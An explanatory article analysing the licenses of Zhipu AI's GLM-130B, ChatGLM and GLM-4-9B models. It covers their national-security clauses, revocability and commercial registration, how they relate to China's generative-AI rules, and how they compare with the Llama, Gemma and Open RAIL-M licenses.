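# The ChatGLM and GLM-4 model licenses: national-security clauses and commercial registration

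## What a model license is, and the text Zhipu started from

ChatGLM-6B and GLM-4-9B are language models that the Beijing company Zhipu AI and a research group at Tsinghua University released in 2023 and 2024. Anyone could download them, but under terms the developers wrote themselves. One term forbids acts that endanger national security and national unity (the national-security clause). Another required businesses, for a time, to fill in an online form before using the models (commercial registration).

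Chinese license terms have drawn notice because so many companies outside China build on Chinese models. Seth Hays, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), cites research from MIT and the model-hosting site Hugging Face in which Chinese models account for 17.1% of global downloads and American ones for 15.8%. Hays discusses DeepSeek and Tencent rather than Zhipu, but the complaint also applies to Zhipu. Firms that adopt these models accept contracts shaped by Chinese regulation, with loosely worded bans and disputes that go to Chinese courts.

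### Open weights and open source

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever the license allows. Once users have the file and the software to run it, they need nothing further from the developer. With a hosted model, every request passes through the developer's machines, and the developer can close a user's account.

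A model license sets the terms on which others may use, change and pass on the weights. The code that runs the model often has a separate license. Zhipu later adapted the license of GLM-130B, a 2022 model. In the *GLM-130B* repository, the code is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, while a "Model License" covers the weights. A company could therefore use the code in a commercial product without having the right to use the weights in one. The weights were the expensive part, since training them took 96 servers, each with eight high-end graphics processors, for 60 days.

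Publishing the weights does not make a model open source. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), from the Open Source Initiative, sets out ten criteria for an open-source license. The fifth bars discrimination against persons or groups, and the sixth bars discrimination against fields of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. A use restriction (a term that forbids certain purposes rather than certain ways of copying) fails the sixth criterion, however reasonable the ban. An open-source license may remind users that they must obey export controls, but it may not include those controls in its own terms, even though they are already law.

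A developer cannot simply add a list of banned uses to a standard license. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that Apache 2.0 grants rights so broad that they leave no legal room for limits on use, and that the license will often override a usage policy published beside it. A developer who wants legally binding restrictions has to write or borrow a license that includes them. Among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that only 17.8% had custom licenses with built-in use rules, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licenses.

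People often use "open" more loosely than the Initiative would like. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced GLM-130B as an attempt to "open-source" a model of that size, although its license allowed only non-commercial research. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers (2026) proposed clearer labels. They reserve "Open Weights" for models under an open-source license and use "Weights Available" for models with commercial, geographical or use-case restrictions, which would include ChatGLM-6B and GLM-4-9B. The Open Source Initiative (2026) spent three months helping to draft the text. The text is non-binding, and many researchers still call both kinds of model open-weight.

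### Zhipu and KEG

Zhipu was founded in 2019 and grew out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, which published the early models under the account name THUDM. Since 2025 the company has used the name Z.ai internationally. In 2022 the company and the university were closely linked. The GLM-130B paper lists 19 authors, of whom 17 gave Tsinghua as an affiliation and three gave Zhipu (one gave both). Three of the Tsinghua authors had done part of the work as Zhipu interns. In *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, The Next Web identifies Jie Tang, one of the two team leads, as the company's founder. Zhipu's main business is Model as a Service, which means it hosts models and sells access to run or fine-tune them. It opened that platform in 2021, a year before the GLM-130B weights were released for free.

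### The GLM-130B license: who grants what

The license is about a page long. AboutCode's public catalogue of license texts reproduces it in full as *GLM-130B License* and lists it under "Non-Commercial".

The licensor is "the GLM-130B Model Team", not Tsinghua or Zhipu, and nothing in the text indicates that the team is a legal entity. The only contact is a Google Groups address. Anyone who wanted to enforce the license would presumably first have to show a court which person or institution the name refers to. In the license, "Software" means only the model parameters.

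A single sentence contains the whole grant, and most of its adjectives matter to a user:

- *Non-exclusive*: the team can give the same permission to anyone else.
- *Worldwide*: the permission holds in every country.
- *Royalty-free*: the user pays nothing.
- *Non-transferable*: the user cannot hand the permission to someone else. A company that buys a start-up cannot assume that the start-up's license comes with it.
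- *Non-sublicensable*: the user cannot grant permission to others. If a laboratory fine-tunes the model and posts the result, people who download it need their own permission from the team.
- *Revocable*: the team can take the permission back.

The license permits use "solely" for non-commercial research but does not define that term. It clearly covers a university group writing a paper. It is less clear whether it covers a company's research department that tests the model before deciding what to build, or an academic who does the same work under an industry contract.

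The license's most worrying feature for a user is that the team can revoke it. It lists no grounds for revocation and sets no notice period or procedure, so on its wording the team could withdraw permission from someone who had complied with every term. The Apache license on the code is irrevocable, so a research group relying on both licenses could lose its right to use the model while keeping its right to the software. A closing note states that the license "is subject to update to a more comprehensive version", but not whether an update would bind people who already had the weights. Revocation has a practical limit, because no clause requires a user who loses permission to delete the 260-gigabyte file.

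The text is also unclear about sharing. It grants only "use", but a later sentence requires users to include the license notice in all copies, and the restrictions forbid copying and distribution only for certain purposes. The sensible reading is that researchers may share the weights with other researchers. The confusion is probably due partly to poor drafting. The notice sentence and the warranty disclaimer match those of the MIT License, a short standard license that allows almost any use if the copyright notice stays in place. The borrowed notice sentence refers to "the above copyright notice", but no copyright notice appears above it.

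### The bans

The first restriction forbids using, copying, changing or distributing the weights, in whole or in part, for "any commercial, military, or illegal purposes". The military ban depends on the purpose of the use rather than on who the user is, so a soldier could arguably study linguistics with the model, but a civilian contractor could not use it to plan strikes. The license has no definition that settles whether logistics software, military hospitals or university work with defense funding would count as military. It makes no exception for any country's forces, so on its face it binds the Chinese military as much as the American. It also doesn't specify whose law determines what is "illegal".

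The next clause, on national security, prohibits using the weights for "any act that may undermine China's national security and national unity". The same sentence covers harm to the public interest and to people's rights and interests. The threshold is low, because "may undermine" requires no actual damage. The English text names China, but not every later version does. The ChatGLM-6B Model Team's *The ChatGLM-6B License*, which Zhipu based on this text, has the clause in both languages, and the Chinese refers only to 国家安全和国家统一, "national security and national unity". A Chinese reader would be unlikely to take that to mean another country's security, but the wording of the two versions differs.

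The license does not specify who decides whether an act endangers China's security. Because the license is revocable, the team can act on its own view of the clause and leave the user to object, so most disagreements would never reach court. If one did, a Beijing court would apply Chinese law, and China's National Security Law of 2015 defines national security broadly enough to include economic development and other major interests of the state.

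The clause also has no territorial limit. The grant is worldwide and the bans apply to "you" regardless of location, so a researcher in Taipei or Berlin accepts the same promise as one in Shanghai. However, a foreign court might well refuse to enforce a promise to protect another state's unity.

The clause is hardest to apply to speech. As written, it governs what the user does with the weights ("use the Software for any act") and sets no standard for what the model may generate, unlike China's later content rules for public AI services. But publishing is an act, so if a user asks the model about the status of Taiwan and posts the answer, the post could be read narrowly as ordinary use of a text generator or broadly as an act against national unity. Hays gives a similarly broad reading to a Tencent clause about the "social ethics and moral standards" of other countries, which he thinks could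 cover outputs about Taiwan or the Cultural Revolution. No court has tested his prediction, but nothing in the GLM-130B wording excludes an equivalent reading.

The remaining clauses protect the licensor. The weights come "as is", without warranty, and the team accepts no liability for losses as far as the law permits. Chinese law governs the license, and any dispute goes to the People's Court of Haidian District in Beijing, where Tsinghua has its campus. A foreign user would have to defend a claim abroad and in Chinese. The jurisdiction clause is also awkward for the licensor, which would have to win in Haidian and then persuade a court in the user's country to enforce the judgment. Hays suggests Singapore, London or Hong Kong as neutral venues.

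### What happens on breach

The license contains no penalty, no audit right and no clause that ends it automatically when a user breaks a term. The licensor can therefore only revoke the permission or sue. Either response requires knowing about the breach, and Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models can rarely monitor how people use them.

A lawsuit could rest on copyright or on contract. Copyright binds everybody, including a stranger who gets the weights from a friend, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes how American law also distinguishes between conditions and covenants in a license. A condition limits the permission itself, so breaking it can be copyright infringement. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission, and breaking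 it is at most a breach of contract. In the GLM-130B license, the research-only limit is part of the grant and looks like a condition. The national-security clause begins "You will not use" and reads more like a covenant, which would make it the weaker of the two in an American court.

The GLM-130B text calls itself a "copyright license", which assumes that copyright protects model weights. That is unsettled. Henderson and Lemley think that it usually does not, because American copyright requires a human author and the training process, rather than a person, sets the individual values of a model's billions of parameters. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to developers, who choose the data and the method but leave the rest to the algorithm. They add that weights are functional,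 more like a procedure than an expression. There is a reasonable objection that developers shape models deliberately, and researchers have trained models to express particular political views. Henderson and Lemley consider that control too general to count as authorship. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, also describes weights as the product of training rather than of human authorship.

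For a license under Chinese law, a ruling from Beijing matters more. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had built a model that turns users' faces into comic characters in real time. About seven weeks later, a rival, Yiruike, launched a very similar effect in its app, and Douyin sued. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models highly identical in structure and parameters and ruled for Douyin under unfair-competition law, not copyright, as National Law Review reported in *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). That September the Supreme People's Court added the case to its list of typical cases, which it publishes so that courts across the country rule alike, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

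The ruling is of limited help to Zhipu because Yiruike had taken a competitor's model without permission and used it to compete for the same users. Someone who downloads public weights with the developer's permission and then uses them for a military project has broken a promise, but has not obviously competed with anyone. A contract claim looks better against that user, but it applies only to people who accepted the license.

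### The later licenses

Zhipu adapted this text for its own models before adopting the MIT License in 2025. The GLM-5.3 license followed in August 2026. The table is based on commit histories from THUDM (2023), the ChatGLM-6B text, *The glm-4-9b License* and, for GLM-5.2, a report by gentic.news.

| Date | Model | Commercial terms | Use restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGLM-6B, first version | Non-commercial research only | Military or illegal purposes; national-security clause; harm to the public interest or to people's rights |
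| July 2023 | ChatGLM-6B, revised version | No commercial ban in the license text | Military or illegal purposes; national-security clause; harm to the public interest or to people's rights |
| June 2024 | GLM-4-9B | Free after commercial registration | Military or illegal purposes; national-security clause; harm to the public interest or public order; infringement of trade secrets, intellectual property, reputation, portrait or property rights; breach of laws, policies or ethical standards where the user is |
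| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Free under the MIT License | None |

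## ChatGLM in 2023: commercial registration and China's content rules

ChatGLM-6B was small enough for ordinary businesses to use. According to THUDM, a compressed version ran on a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory. During 2023 Zhipu went from forbidding commercial use of its small models to allowing it free of charge. It put some of the new terms in the license file and others on the page where people download the weights, and the two sets of terms are not fully consistent.

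### License changes from March to July

THUDM's file history on Hugging Face lists versions of the ChatGLM-6B license from March 13, May 24 and July 8, 2023. The March version was probably an unaltered copy of the GLM-130B license, because in May the ChatGLM-6B Model Team changed the title and the definitions of "Licensor" and "Software" to name ChatGLM-6B. If so, the license that came with ChatGLM-6B for those ten weeks, read literally, gave permission to use GLM-130B instead.

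The May version also added a Chinese text above the English one. It reads like a translation from the English: the list of restricted acts contains 复制 ("copy") twice, once for "copy" and once for "reproduce". No clause specifies which language prevails. The Chinese version of the national-security clause omits the word "China", and it differs from the English in two other ways:

- The English covers any act that "may undermine" security. The Chinese covers acts that endanger it (危害) and has no "may".
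- The English protects "the rights and interests of human beings". The Chinese phrase, 人身权益, refers to rights of the person, such as health and reputation, and would not normally include property.

The English text is stricter on both points. A court in Beijing would presumably use the Chinese version, so a foreign user who reads only the English may overestimate what the clause forbids.

On July 8 the ChatGLM-6B Model Team removed the license's ban on commercial use. It deleted the clause limiting the grant to non-commercial research and dropped commercial use from the list of forbidden purposes, leaving only military and illegal ones. The team also changed the contact address from a Google Groups list to a Zhipu company mailbox, although the licensor remained the "Model Team". The same edit added a note that the license did not cover ChatGLM2-6B or later models.

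Zhipu had released ChatGLM2-6B two weeks earlier with its own license file. THUDM (2023) lists versions of that file from June 25 and July 14. The June text almost certainly banned commercial use. The July 14 edit changed the grant and the list of forbidden purposes, the two provisions Zhipu had just loosened for the older model, and *The ChatGLM2-6B License* (ChatGLM2-6B Model Team) words them the same way as the older model's license. So for six days, the older model's license allowed commercial use while ChatGLM2-6B's almost certainly did not.

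A business that wanted to use ChatGLM2-6B between June 25 and July 14 probably had to write to Zhipu for permission. The evidence is thin. An early, undated copy of the project's GitHub page, listed as Ecosyste.ms' *ChatGLM2-6B*, has a Zhipu email address in its license section and no link to a form. A firm that went ahead without asking would have breached the license.

Zhipu and KEG announced the change for both models on July 14. Longport's *Big Model "Android Moment"* reported that ChatGLM-6B had passed 3 million downloads by then and ChatGLM2-6B 1.2 million. It also noted reports from the previous day that Meta was preparing a commercial version of LLaMA. Competition for developers could explain the timing, though Zhipu's stated reason was to support China's open-source model ecosystem.

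### The questionnaire

Also on July 14, THUDM added a line to the ChatGLM2-6B model page under the heading "More Open License". It left academics free to use the weights and let businesses use them at no charge "after completing the questionnaire". The purpose of the questionnaire is clearer in the Chinese version, which has businesses fill it in to register (登记). The first edit to the ChatGLM-6B page after its license change added the same sentence and a link to the same form.

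Neither license file mentions a questionnaire, registration or approval, so it is debatable whether a firm that skipped the form had permission. The license grants the rights in the weights, and after July it did not limit them to research. The model page refers readers to the license for the terms on the weights. Someone who got the files from another user might never have seen that page, since the only thing the license requires copies to include is its own notice.

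Zhipu could reply that the page attached a condition to its offer, so a firm that downloaded the weights there could not accept the offer and ignore the condition. China's Civil Code requires courts to interpret contracts in light of their purpose and good faith, and a judge could well read the page and the license together. Even then, the stakes look small, because use was free and Zhipu would have trouble proving a loss. Its better remedy was to revoke the license, which it could do without giving a reason.

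The form's questions are not known, and it is unclear whether Zhipu could turn a company down. "Completing the questionnaire" suggests that submitting it was enough, but Longport's report of the announcement describes free use "after completing enterprise registration and obtaining authorization", which implies a decision by Zhipu. The THUDM wording on the page for CodeGeeX2-6B, a related coding model, also suggests that approval was needed, since users fill in the form to apply (申请) for commercial use. There is no public record of Zhipu refusing an applicant.

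The registration form was first hosted on Feishu, an office-software service. On July 19 THUDM changed the link to Zhipu's own platform, where the company sells access to its hosted models. The registrations would have given Zhipu a list of businesses that already used its models and might pay for a larger one. That list may have been more useful to Zhipu than any legal control, although the company never described the form as a sales tool.

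Zhipu kept the questionnaire for the next generation, *ChatGLM3-6B*. In August 2026 the *ChatGLM2-6B* model page still included a request for businesses to register, and Hugging Face reported 429,014 monthly downloads of the model.

### The Interim Measures

While Zhipu was loosening its terms, China's government was finishing its first regulation on chatbots and similar services. The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, signed by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies, are dated July 10, 2023 and took effect on August 15. Zhipu cannot have written its national-security clause to comply with the Measures, because the clause was already in the GLM-130B license of 2022. The clause and the Measures both draw on phrases that Chinese internet law had used for years.

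An English translation is available as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires people who provide or use generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that the law prohibits. Its list covers content that:

- incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system;
- endangers national security and interests or harms the country's image;
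- incites separatism or undermines national unity and social stability;
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination;
- is violent or obscene, or is false and harmful.

The article also has provisions on discrimination, intellectual property, trade secrets, personal rights and the accuracy of outputs.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. A laboratory that downloads the open-weight ChatGLM2-6B to study it, or a bank that uses it only to summarize internal memos, therefore falls outside the Measures.

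Article 17 also requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator. In practice, regulators have treated public chatbots as such services. Neither this filing nor commercial registration with Zhipu can substitute for the other.

| | ChatGLM2-6B license (July 14, 2023) | Interim Measures |
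|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who uses the weights under the license | Providers of public services and their users |
| What they forbid | Purposes and acts: military or illegal purposes, endangering national security and unity, harming the public interest or people's rights | Mainly outputs: the content listed in Article 4 |
| Where they apply | Worldwide | Services to the public in mainland China |
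| Who enforces them | The licensor, by revoking permission or suing in Haidian | The internet regulator and other authorities |

If a chatbot produces a separatist slogan that nobody asked for, the operator has arguably not breached the license, because it has not used the model for an act against national unity. Under the Measures, however, the provider is responsible for the content. It must stop the output, remove it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

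Regulators can also enforce their rules more easily than Zhipu can enforce its license. Zhipu would have to discover a breach and decide that it was worth suing someone who had paid it nothing. Regulators can inspect a service and order it to suspend operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) notes that the final text dropped a draft provision for fining providers who ignored orders to correct violations. The final text kept a general reference to punishment by the competent authorities and to possible criminal liability.

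### How developers passed the rules on

Zhipu's license does not mention assessment or filing. On the project's GitHub page, however, the ChatGLM2-6B team asks developers not to use the model, the code or anything derived from them for purposes that could harm the country and society, or in any service that has not gone through safety assessment and filing. The team phrases this as an earnest request (恳请), and the license does not incorporate it. The request probably served mainly to put on record that whoever ran the service was responsible for filing.

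Other Chinese developers published similar terms. The *声明与协议/Terms and Conditions* for Skywork, a model from the Chinese company Kunlun, prohibits activities that threaten national or societal security. It also asks users not to use the model in internet services that lack "appropriate security reviews and records". "Records" is a poor translation of 备案, which means filing, and English readers could easily take it to mean record-keeping. The document also disclaims liability for "public opinion risks", which is unusual in a software disclaimer but an obvious concern for a Chinese developer.

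The companies set different terms for commercial use. Skywork let businesses use its model without an application. Baichuan, another Chinese developer, offered Baichuan 2 free to businesses that first obtained an official commercial license by email. Each company could therefore choose whether to require a commercial sign-up, but terms on security and filing followed from rules that every Chinese developer faced.

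### A chatbot in September 2023

Suppose a company in Hangzhou fine-tunes ChatGLM2-6B and opens a chatbot to the Chinese public in September 2023, with paid subscriptions. Its obligations come from several documents:

- *The license*: The company may not use the weights for military or illegal purposes or breach the national-security clause. If it passes on copies of the weights it must include the license notice, but a hosted chatbot gives users only text, so this duty would not arise.
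- *The model page*: The company must complete Zhipu's questionnaire before it uses the model commercially.
- *The GitHub page*: The project team asks the company not to launch before it has completed the assessment and filing.
- *The Interim Measures*: The company must assess and file the service, keep Article 4 content out of its answers, protect what users type in, handle complaints and act on illegal content. It must also use base models from lawful sources. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the Cybersecurity Law may require it to verify users' real identities.

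The rule on lawful sources may have been the company's best reason to fill in the questionnaire. Zhipu was unlikely to sue over a missing form, but a regulator reviewing the service could ask where the model came from and on what terms, and a registration would help the company answer.

If the company launches without filing, it breaks the regulation. It may also break the license, depending on how one reads "illegal purposes". The chatbot's purpose, answering customers' questions, is lawful, and only the manner of the launch is not. A licensor that wanted to end the relationship would argue that an unlawful launch counts as an illegal purpose, though it would hardly need to, because it can revoke the license.

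If the company uses the model only for its own staff, the Measures do not apply, but the license and the questionnaire still do. The same is true of a firm in Munich that runs a public chatbot for German customers. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the scope as services to the public within Chinese territory.

A launch in late 2026 would involve more work, because newer rules apply alongside the Interim Measures. Since September 2025, labeling rules have required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file data. A national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and sets detailed requirements for training data and for testing a model's answers. An amended Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2026. Under an earlier technical document,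 TC260-003 of February 2024, providers building on another company's base model were already supposed to choose one that had itself gone through filing. This made a downstream firm depend on its supplier's dealings with the regulator, which no term in Zhipu's license had done.

### Do these licenses carry Chinese politics abroad?

Writing for CEPA, Hays argues that foreign companies import Chinese political rules when they accept Chinese model licenses. His examples come from DeepSeek and Tencent, not Zhipu. He traces Tencent's "social ethics" clause to Article 4 of China's regulation on synthetic media, which also requires "correct political direction". He says that phrases that look harmless in English have a specific ideological meaning in China's legal system. He also objects that DeepSeek left out a restriction, common in Western "responsible AI" licenses, on using AI for law enforcement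 and asylum decisions.

Part of Hays's argument fits ChatGLM better than it fits his own examples. He has to trace the Tencent wording back through a translation to show that it is political, but the English ChatGLM text explicitly mentions China's national security and national unity, so a developer in Taipei can see the problem without an expert's help. His objection to Chinese courts also applies to the ChatGLM license.

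The rest of his argument fits the 2023 ChatGLM licenses less well, since they contain nothing about social ethics, socialist values or political direction. His point about law enforcement also has little force here, because Zhipu used a one-page text that never had a detailed list of banned uses, rather than taking a responsible-AI license and removing the inconvenient parts. The most openly political rules, in Article 4 of the Interim Measures, do not bind the firm in Munich.

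The importance of the remaining clause depends on whether anyone would enforce it. Hays wants governments to watch for Chinese developers who use their licenses abusively against licensees, but he cites no case of this. For most foreign users of ChatGLM, the practical risk in 2023 was probably closer to a due-diligence problem, because a buyer's or investor's lawyers might object to a revocable license with a clause on Chinese national unity. Hays's proposal for a neutral venue would help with the choice of court, but a tribunal in Singapore would still have to decide what undermines China's national unity.

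## The GLM-4-9B license of 2024 compared with Western licenses

When Zhipu and KEG released GLM-4-9B in June 2024, they moved the commercial registration requirement from the model page into the license. Under *The glm-4-9b License*, academic researchers may use the model for free, and businesses may do so after filling in a form on Zhipu's platform. Businesses that skipped the form could no longer argue that it wasn't mentioned in the license, as ChatGLM2-6B users could. The license doesn't cover use that is neither academic nor commercial, which may include use by hobbyists and charities.

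The Chinese version says that commercial users must (需) register. The English version is weaker. It invites them to "please do so here", with a link, and a line break separates this from the words "Complete registration".

### Duties borrowed from Llama

The license also introduced attribution requirements. Anyone who distributes GLM-4 models, or offers a product or service that uses them, must supply a copy of the license and display "Built with glm-4". Anyone who uses GLM-4 to build or improve another model and then releases it must begin its name with "glm-4". Both requirements closely follow those in the Llama 3 license, which Meta (2024) had published about seven weeks earlier.

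| Llama 3 | GLM-4-9B, English | GLM-4-9B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| "prominently display 'Built with Meta Llama 3'" | "Prominently display 'Built with glm-4'" | Same meaning |
| "about page" | "related page" | 关于页面, "about page" |
| "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" | "create, train, operate, or otherwise improve assigned or available AI models" | 微调, "fine-tune"; 已分发, "distributed" |
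| "include 'Llama 3' at the beginning of any such AI model name" | "add 'glm-4' to the beginning of any such AI model name" | Same meaning |

The mistakes in the English suggest that someone at Zhipu or KEG translated Meta's clause into Chinese, and that a person or a program then translated it back without reference to the original. For example, "operate" makes little sense in a list of ways to build a model, but the corresponding Chinese word means "fine-tune", as in Meta's text.

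Other Chinese developers used Meta's license as a template. A 2025 study with the Open Source Initiative reproduces a license for Alibaba's Qwen models whose grant matches Meta's almost word for word. Alibaba also adopted Meta's user limit but lowered it from 700 million monthly users to 100 million.

Zhipu left out Llama 3's user limit, its long list of banned uses and its ban on using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that last ban in Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) marks up the changes between the two versions. In exchange, Llama 3.1 extended the naming duty to models trained on Llama's output. GLM-4-9B's naming duty covers models made with GLM-4 "materials", and it is unclear whether these include text generated by the model.

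### Security, morals and local law

The English version of the national-security clause no longer mentions China. It forbids behavior that "endangers national security and unity", which drops the older "may undermine" and matches the Chinese. A reader outside China could take this to mean any country's security, though a court in Beijing's Haidian District probably would not. The translator probably just followed the Chinese wording, since the English elsewhere also looks like a translation, but Zhipu may have wanted a less conspicuous clause.

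The clause now also names particular rights of others, such as reputation and trade secrets, and adds "public order". The Chinese text has the fuller phrase 公序良俗, "public order and good morals", a standard that Chinese courts use to invalidate contracts. Hays's complaint about vague moral terms therefore fits this license better than the 2023 licenses, which contained little it could apply to, although a foreign user reading the English would not see the word "morals".

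A separate sentence requires users to follow the laws, policies and ethical standards of the place where they use the model. The 2023 text left open whether a company in China would breach the license by launching a public chatbot without the required filing. Under the new sentence it does, whatever "illegal purposes" means. In Germany, a user who violates data-protection law when using the model also breaches the contract with Zhipu. Even a government policy that is not legally binding would become a license term.

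### Revocable and irrevocable

The first English text described the license as both "irrevocable" and "revocable". The Chinese had 不可转让, "non-transferable", where the English had "irrevocable", so the contradiction was a translation error. The English text also called the license "photo-free", presumably meaning royalty-free. The file history in THUDM's *glm-4-9b* dates this version to June 4, 2024 and the correction to June 8. The license file for GLM-4V-9B, a related model that also accepts images, received the same corrected sentence.

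Someone who downloaded the weights during those four days could still argue that Zhipu had given up its right to revoke. China's Civil Code requires ambiguous standard terms to be read against the party that supplied them, which would help the user, while the clear Chinese text would help Zhipu. Like the ChatGLM-6B license, this one has no clause specifying which language version prevails.

### Four licenses from 2022 to 2024

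This section compares the GLM-4-9B license with three Western licenses. The Llama 3 license incorporates Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, so breaking the policy breaks the license. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024) likewise put most of the banned uses in a separate policy. The third license, Open RAIL-M, is a Responsible AI License (RAIL), a type that combines broad, open-source-style permissions with a list of forbidden uses. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the BLOOM language model, wrote it.

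| | GLM-4-9B | Llama 3 | Gemma | Open RAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Free after registration | Free, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users at the model's release | Free | Free |
| Attribution and naming | "Built with glm-4"; names of derived models start with "glm-4" | "Built with Meta Llama 3"; names of derived models start with "Llama 3" | Notice file with copies; no naming duty | Existing notices stay in place; no naming duty |
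| Military use | Forbidden | Forbidden, along with warfare, espionage and nuclear uses | No clause in the main terms | No specific clause |
| Security wording | National security and unity | US arms-trafficking regulations; trade compliance laws | None in the main terms | None |
| Ending the license | Revocable, with no grounds required | On breach; user must delete the model | On breach; user must delete the model | Copyright license is irrevocable |
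| Law and court | Chinese law; Haidian, Beijing | California law and courts | California law; Santa Clara County | Not specified |

Meta's terms also serve American security interests by forbidding use for activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the U.S. export rules for weapons and military technology. A company can look up what ITAR covers and ask an export lawyer about doubtful cases, but the GLM-4-9B license's term "national unity" is less precise and has no comparable list.

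Of the four, only the RAIL explicitly bans use in law enforcement, immigration and asylum decisions, though Google's separate policy may also do so. Meta's policy has no such ban, so its absence from DeepSeek's license, which Hays criticized, is not a reliable sign of Chinese influence. The DeepSeek license reproduced in the Open Source Initiative study follows much of the RAIL's list of restrictions and adds a ban on military use.

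Zhipu's right to revoke the license without cause is unusual in this group but not unique to China. xAI's license for Grok 2, reproduced in the same study, is also revocable. Google and BigScience reserve the right to restrict use remotely when a user breaks the terms. That could matter for a hosted model, but neither could remotely restrict a copy on someone else's computer.

### A German chatbot

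A firm in Leipzig fine-tunes GLM-4-9B on customer-service records and sells access to the resulting chatbot. Under Zhipu's license it has to:

- register with Zhipu before using the model commercially;
- display "Built with glm-4" on its website, in the chatbot or in the documentation, and supply a copy of the license;
- start the fine-tuned model's name with "glm-4" if it makes the model available to others;
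- avoid military or illegal purposes, threats to national security and unity, and violations of public order or other people's rights;
- comply with German and EU law, and with local policies and ethical standards.

It is debatable whether selling access to a chatbot makes the underlying model "available". A firm can easily comply, though, because the duty applies to the model's name and the firm can call the chatbot what it likes. The license also doesn't define "prominently". The best guide, though it doesn't bind Zhipu, is Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, where Meta accepts a credit in the first few sentences of an "about" page but not in a footnote or on the last page of a four-page article.

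Had the firm chosen Llama 3, it would not have had to register, since it is nowhere near 700 million users. It would have had to:

- display "Built with Meta Llama 3", supply a copy of the license and start the model's name with "Llama 3";
- follow the acceptable use policy and not allow customers to break it;
- tell users about known dangers of the system and not present its output as human-written;
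- refrain from using the output to improve any other large language model;
- comply with trade rules, and cover Meta's losses if a third party sued over the firm's use.

Meta could lose some customers because of the policy. It says that an electricity company may not use Llama to manage the grid, but that an operator of critical infrastructure registered under Germany's BSI Act may use it for unrelated work. A chatbot that answers questions about electricity bills would presumably be allowed.

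The Llama 3 license imposes more duties than the GLM-4-9B license, but it is safer to build a business on. Meta can end it only if the licensee breaches it or sues over intellectual property in Llama, whereas Zhipu can revoke its license at will. An EU-based firm would contract with Meta's Irish company, although disputes would still go to California. From Llama 3.2 on, however, Meta did not license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU. Zhipu's license has no such exclusion.

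### The Chinese military and Llama

In the best-known case involving a military ban, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorized and violated its policy.

Meta had few other options. It could terminate the license and demand that the researchers delete the model, but it could not check whether they had. According to its FAQ, Meta cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out. It could also have sued in California, but a judgment there against a Chinese military institute would have been almost useless.

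According to Startup Daily, Meta opened Llama to US defense and national security agencies and their private partners three days after the Reuters report. The exception reportedly also covered similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* lists Lockheed Martin, Amazon's cloud division and Oracle among the partners. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin had reportedly already built Llama into its AI systems, so Meta had probably been preparing the exception before the Reuters report appeared.

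The ban seems to have mattered to Lockheed Martin and Oracle, which had contracts and reputations to protect, but it did not stop the Chinese researchers. Similarly, GLM-4-9B's ban would probably lead a large American defense contractor to avoid the model or ask for permission, but a military laboratory that didn't care about Zhipu's terms could still download it.

### Lost terms and missing enforcement

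License terms can also be lost unintentionally when someone fine-tunes a model and uploads the result without a license, so the next user never learns that the original had restrictions. A Hugging Face search in the 2025 study with the Open Source Initiative found 20,069 models with "open" in their names or metadata. Most were based on larger models, and 58% had an "unknown" license.

That figure is only indirect evidence of lost terms. The study did not compare each model with the one it came from, and a model with no license entry in its metadata may still have a license file. The study left tracing whether restrictions survive from one model to the next for future work. Still, a user who relies on the metadata would find no terms for more than half of these models.

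BigScience and Google tried to prevent such losses by requiring anyone who passes a model on to include the use restrictions in their own agreement with the recipient. Zhipu and Meta require only that a copy of the license accompany the model. Both methods fail once one person in the chain ignores them. Zhipu would then have little more than the uncertain copyright in the weights to rely on against later users.

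There is no public record of Zhipu revoking a GLM-4-9B license or suing anyone for breaching one. That is weak evidence about compliance, because Zhipu could revoke permission by private email. Other developers have also disclosed little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published their use rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

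### The case for restrictions

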